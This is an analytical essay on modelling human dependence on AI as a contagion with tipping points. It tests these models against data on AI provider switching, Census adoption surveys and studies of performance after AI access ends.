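In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026) adapt an epidemiological model to describe people as uncoupled from language models, coupled to them, or persistently dependent on them. In the model, use spreads through social contact, people can recover from it, and widespread use reinforces itself. Above a critical threshold, a small increase in adoption can set off a rapid shift towards dependence and an abrupt loss of competence. The control parameter is the strength of transmission relative to recovery, so they propose reducing transmission and making it easier for people to stop.

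Krakauer co-wrote the paper, so its agreement with his model is not independent support. The technology site HotHardware, in *Are LLMs Rotting Your Brain?*, points out that the paper is theoretical rather than experimental. It also notes that the paper distinguishes uses of AI that extend a person's competence from uses that replace the thinking behind it. Counting users alone would therefore overstate dependence.

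A simpler contagion equation, with only users and non-users, shows how reinforcement can produce hysteresis. It is an original illustration, not the model of Solé and colleagues. Suppose

dx/dt = x((b + 3x)(1 − x) − 1),

where people give up AI at a rate of 1, b is the strength of ordinary transmission, and 3x is the extra pull of widespread use. The state without users loses stability at b = 1, and use then jumps to about 67%. When transmission weakens again, use persists until b has fallen to about 0.46, where a fold removes the upper state. Recovery near zero use slows in a straight line as 1 − b, while recovery near the upper state follows the square-root law. If advertising or preinstalled software also recruited people directly, the upward shift would become a fold too.

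| Model | Control parameter | How the unaided state ends | Return | What an observer would see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and crowding, no spontaneous switching | Benefit of AI | Transcritical bifurcation | None once nobody works unaided | Nothing, unless some people try AI |
| Skills and crowding, with spontaneous switching | Benefit of AI | Fold | Possible at a much lower benefit | Slower recovery and larger swings in AI use |
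| Capability and delegation | Capability of AI | Transcritical bifurcation | Not by making AI worse, but possible by removing it | Trial delegation fades more slowly, while skill recovers as before |
| Contagion with persistent dependence | Transmission relative to recovery | Threshold followed by a rapid shift | Requires less transmission and easier exit | Probably longer-lasting bursts of use |

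The last entry is an inference from the simple contagion equation.

### An urn inside the fold model

Frigerio and colleagues also propose adding an urn process to their model, which currently treats the similarity of AI outputs as fixed. They relate the crowding penalty to how differently people and AI systems spread their work over possible ideas. If human work covers very many categories evenly and AI work covers eight, a suitable weight on overlap gives the default penalty of 0.25. If AI work covers twenty, the penalty falls to 0.10. The fold on the way up then moves only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the fold on the way down moves from 0.79 to 0.65. More varied AI output makes widespread use harder to reverse because it weakens one reason to go back to unaided work.

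In the proposed extension, human and AI outputs would both enter a pool from which people and AI systems draw later outputs. Ideas that happened to be common early would become more common, as in a Pólya urn. Suppose a pool starts with one output in each of ten categories, and each new output copies an existing one at random. The chance that two later outputs match would vary from one history to another and average about 18%, compared with 10% if the categories stayed equal. Chance events early on could therefore affect where the fold lies, and so how far the benefit of AI must fall before people return to unaided work.

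A shared pool could also make human work resemble AI work. The crowding penalty depends on the difference between the two, so it would shrink towards zero even as everyone's output became more alike. Without the penalty, and with ρ still at 1, the population would tip back only when the AI benefit fell to about 0.56.

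## Data on switching AI providers and on losing access to AI

The data available for testing these models mostly cover which AI company people pay, whether a firm uses AI at all, and how well people perform just after losing access to AI.

### A lead that changed hands

In Arthur's model, a lead that has passed a barrier keeps growing. OpenAI earned more than twice as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic seems to have overtaken it by the following summer:

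| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | About $9 billion |
| Summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (reported in August) | Over $65 billion (end of July) |
| Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | No comparable figure |

These figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so one strong month can change the companies' ranking. Reuters had a single source for Anthropic's $65 billion, and Axios relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI's $70 billion. OpenAI's figure would imply that its annualised revenue grew by up to three-quarters in less than seven weeks.

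Revenue is also a poor measure of the number of adopters. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analyses spending by American firms that use Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and handles invoices, and finds that 1% of firms provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue would therefore rise by 80% if those firms doubled their spending, even with no new adopters, and would fall by only about 10% if half of the other firms left.

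Revenue does not measure delegation either. According to Kharazian, the average price of a million tokens (the units of text that models process) fell 21% in a month, while AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures covered the same purchases, the firms would have used about 29% more tokens.

Ramp's count of paying firms is closer to an adoption share. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 35.9% of firms on Ramp paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic in January 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic moved ahead in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports later figures, with Anthropic leading by 41% to 39% in May and by nearly 44% to nearly 40% in July. Both companies' shares are about seven points higher in May than in April, so Ramp probably revised its method, and the two sets of figures should not be treated as one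 series. By October, Anthropic led by 44.8% to 40.6%.

The reversal shows that OpenAI's early lead had not locked in among these firms. Anthropic's lead could still lock in, but there is little sign of this yet. That lead hardly widened between July and October, and the share of firms paying a third company, SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

Ramp's customers are mostly American, and technology firms are overrepresented among them. The figures leave out many large companies that manage their expenses elsewhere, and a firm counts as an adopter however little it uses the AI service.

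### Paying several providers

Unlike Arthur's agents, many firms on Ramp cancel a service or pay for several. About 4% of each provider's customers cancelled every month in early 2026. At that rate, half would leave within 17 months. At the same time, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

Ramp infers from the equal cancellation rates that firms were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Equal rates alone do not show this, but customer numbers limit how much switching could have occurred. OpenAI lost customers equal to about 1.5% of all firms on Ramp in January, and Anthropic must have gained about 3.5% to grow as it did. Even if every firm that left OpenAI had moved to Anthropic, most of Anthropic's new customers would have come from elsewhere.

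In October, 56.8% of firms paid for AI, so at least 28.6% paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers. Ramp had suggested that the overlap would shrink if firms were only trying out a second provider before choosing one, and this lower bound does not rule that out. Ramp's claim that the overlap doubled from 8% in the year to January is doubtful, because Ramp also reports that only 4% of firms paid Anthropic at the start of that year.

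Surveys show that most large companies use several AI providers, but their results differ on which provider leads. In a poll of 100 technology chiefs by the venture-capital firm a16z, 81% used three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier, and OpenAI received 56% of spending, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives OpenAI 27% of enterprise spending in 2025 and Anthropic 40%. The samples and definitions may differ, and the financial interests involved also differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI, while the rival figures match those of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

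*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that companies rarely replace one AI provider with another but often add one. When a company adds a provider, the newcomer gains an adopter without taking one from the incumbent. The leading provider can therefore change quickly even if few companies replace theirs, which would be impossible in a mature market where everyone used one technology.

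Individuals also combine services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 170 active users of AI chat assistants had used an average of 2.83 platforms, and interprets this as a sign of low switching costs. However, its sample was unusually familiar with technology. Claude users who used more models also tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a better service rather than choosing a different one for each task.

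### What keeps users with a provider

*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured one cost of moving a long conversation to another provider. Providers temporarily store the processed text of earlier messages in a cache and charge less for requests that reuse it. The experiment compared the price of sending the same history to a provider that had cached it and to one that had not. The second provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for one of 200,000.

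This large premium is only a temporary barrier to switching, because it reflects the loss of a cache discount that the user would also lose by staying with the first provider and pausing until the cache expired. The second provider's charge was 44–47% below the first provider's charge without a cache.

Other switching costs last longer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that conversation history and the personalisation built on it do not transfer easily. In the a16z survey, switching costs were rising, and many companies kept using older OpenAI models because those models still worked well enough. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. The paper found no dominant model, but it argues that the first model to solve a problem can keep its users because they build habits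 and workflows around it.

Even so, OpenRouter's traffic has shifted a great deal. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that closed models, whose developers do not release them for others to run, accounted for about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025. They held this share even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories accounted for 23%. The two shares do not cover exactly the same models, and switching is easier on OpenRouter than in most companies. The four laboratories' traffic also kept growing, but traffic to other models grew faster.

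Switching costs are weaker evidence of Arthur-type lock-in than they may seem, because they depend on a user's own history with a provider, while Arthur's increasing returns depend on how many other people have adopted it. A firm with years of stored conversations might never leave its provider, but those conversations give a new firm no reason to choose the same one. The new firm might choose it because of shared software or trained colleagues, but the switching data do not measure those effects.

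### Firms' use of AI in the US Census survey

A firm that changes provider may delegate just as much to AI as before. The Census Bureau's survey, run every two weeks, provides the best public series on AI use across the American economy. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI was 17–20% between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. The share was about 18% in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports an increase to 22% by July 2026.

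Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption well so far. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on answers from November 2025 to January 2026, firms' plans implied an adoption share of 22% within six months. Federal Reserve (2026) finds that plans made at the start of 2025 also matched actual adoption by the end of June 2025. This pattern is consistent with smooth growth, but it doesn't rule out a later fold.

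In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function, so earlier data cannot simply extend the series. Poleg's *Firms using AI* therefore plots the answers as two separate series. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that the employment-weighted share on the old question had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32% on the new one. AI use cannot have tripled within weeks, so most of the gap must come from the wording and the method of weighting.

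The indicator procedure from the car-market study needs far more data than the 18 or so readings taken every two weeks between mid-November and July. A window half as long as the record contains nine readings, so the standard error of an autocorrelation estimate is roughly 0.33. In the earlier worked example, autocorrelation rose by only 0.26 as the advantage increased from 1 to 4, and nine readings could not detect a rise that small. Adoption was also rising throughout, and a trend is hard to separate from slow recovery in so short a record.

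Sampling error makes the problem worse. The Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million firms into six panels and surveys each panel once every 12 weeks, so successive readings come from different firms (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). If sampling error had twice the standard deviation of the real fluctuations, a true autocorrelation of 0.8 would appear as 0.16. Estimates for individual sectors, where a fold might appear first, have standard errors of about one to three percentage points, according to the research group EIG.

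If a typical firm reconsiders its use of AI once a year, eight months is only two-thirds of a time unit in the turnover model, whereas the earlier example needed 60 units at each recovery rate. The series also measures whether firms use AI, not how much they delegate to it, so a firm that uses AI to draft the occasional email counts the same as one that relies on it for most decisions.

### Tests after AI assistance ends

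Loss of access could provide a more direct test because its date is known. Researchers can measure how far performance falls, how fast it recovers, and whether recovery takes longer as people become more reliant. Only the last measurement would test for critical slowing down.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in a Turkish high school. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in mathematics practice by about 48%. In a later exam without AI, the same students scored 17% below the control group. This is a one-time loss, and the trial did not measure recovery. The loss may also reflect learning that the students missed, whereas the decay terms in the models describe the loss of existing skill.

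Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults for three experiments. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for a series of problems and then lost it without warning. Everyone finished with three unaided problems and could skip any of them without penalty. The results for those last three problems were:

| Task | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
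|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test taken beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

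How people used AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have other causes, even though the groups had performed similarly at the start.

These experiments also measure one-time losses. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. It is unlikely to be the skill decay that Krakauer models, because with his half-life of 48 days, a skill would decline by only about 0.015% after 15 minutes without practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel more laborious, so people become more inclined to ask for help. This could reinforce delegation much faster than forgetting does, but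 the experiments did not test whether this effect builds up with repeated use.

Longer studies have not measured how quickly people recover after AI assistance ends. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three sessions over four months. The group that used a language model remembered less of what they had just written. Afterwards, 18 volunteers switched conditions for one session, which can show a difference but not a rate of recovery. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates performed worse for some time after AI-assisted coursework. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers would have to test the same people several times after the assistance ended.

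The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of these examinations before and 22% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The result suggests that experienced doctors lost some skill, but it does not show how quickly they would regain it.

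### Bans, refusals and outages

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. It compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing access to ChatGPT reduced the Italian developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Regaining access raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%.

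The fall in the use of new languages complicates the claim that AI causes deskilling. Bonabi and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of learning, which would mean that AI had been helping developers acquire skills. But a developer who publishes code in a new language with AI's help may not be able to write it unaided.

Bonabi and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of the same ban, which compared only the four days before and after it began and found no significant overall change in output. The loss may have taken time to appear, or four days may have been too short a period to detect it. Bonabi and colleagues mainly report average losses and gains over several weeks, not recovery rates. Weekly estimates could show how fast developers adapted, but a single ban cannot show whether adaptation slows as reliance grows. A national ban is also a large disturbance, while the theory of critical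 slowing down describes recovery from small ones.

Withdrawing AI from workplaces could provide smaller disturbances. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experience losing access to language models. Repeated diary entries are a promising way to follow how people adjust, but a change in someone's experience doesn't necessarily mean a change in how much work they delegate.

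Volunteers for studies that restrict AI use may become harder to find as reliance grows. The research organisation METR (2026) began a new trial of AI coding tools in August 2025 and found that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR believes this made its estimate of AI's benefit too low. Such refusals would also distort a test for critical slowing down. If the most reliant people stay away, the remaining volunteers may recover as quickly as earlier ones even though recovery in the wider population has slowed. People may refuse simply because they prefer a tool that saves them time, so the refusals do not prove dependence.

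Unplanned outages avoid this selection and recur at different levels of reliance. Studying them would also be much quicker than running Krakauer's proposed experiment, which raises and then lowers availability. Existing research mainly measures how long the service takes to recover, rather than how long its users take. nocode.tech summarises a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study of incidents at eight public language-model services, in which ChatGPT had fewer but longer incidents than Claude. Downdetector, a website where users report problems, counts those reports but does not measure how long an outage lasts.

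Ten similar outages at a low level of reliance and ten at a high level would be enough to detect a doubling in the time users' delegation takes to return to normal, if researchers could measure that time for each outage with a typical error of about 50%. They would need usage records from several providers at once, because many customers pay more than one, and someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude during an outage is still delegating.
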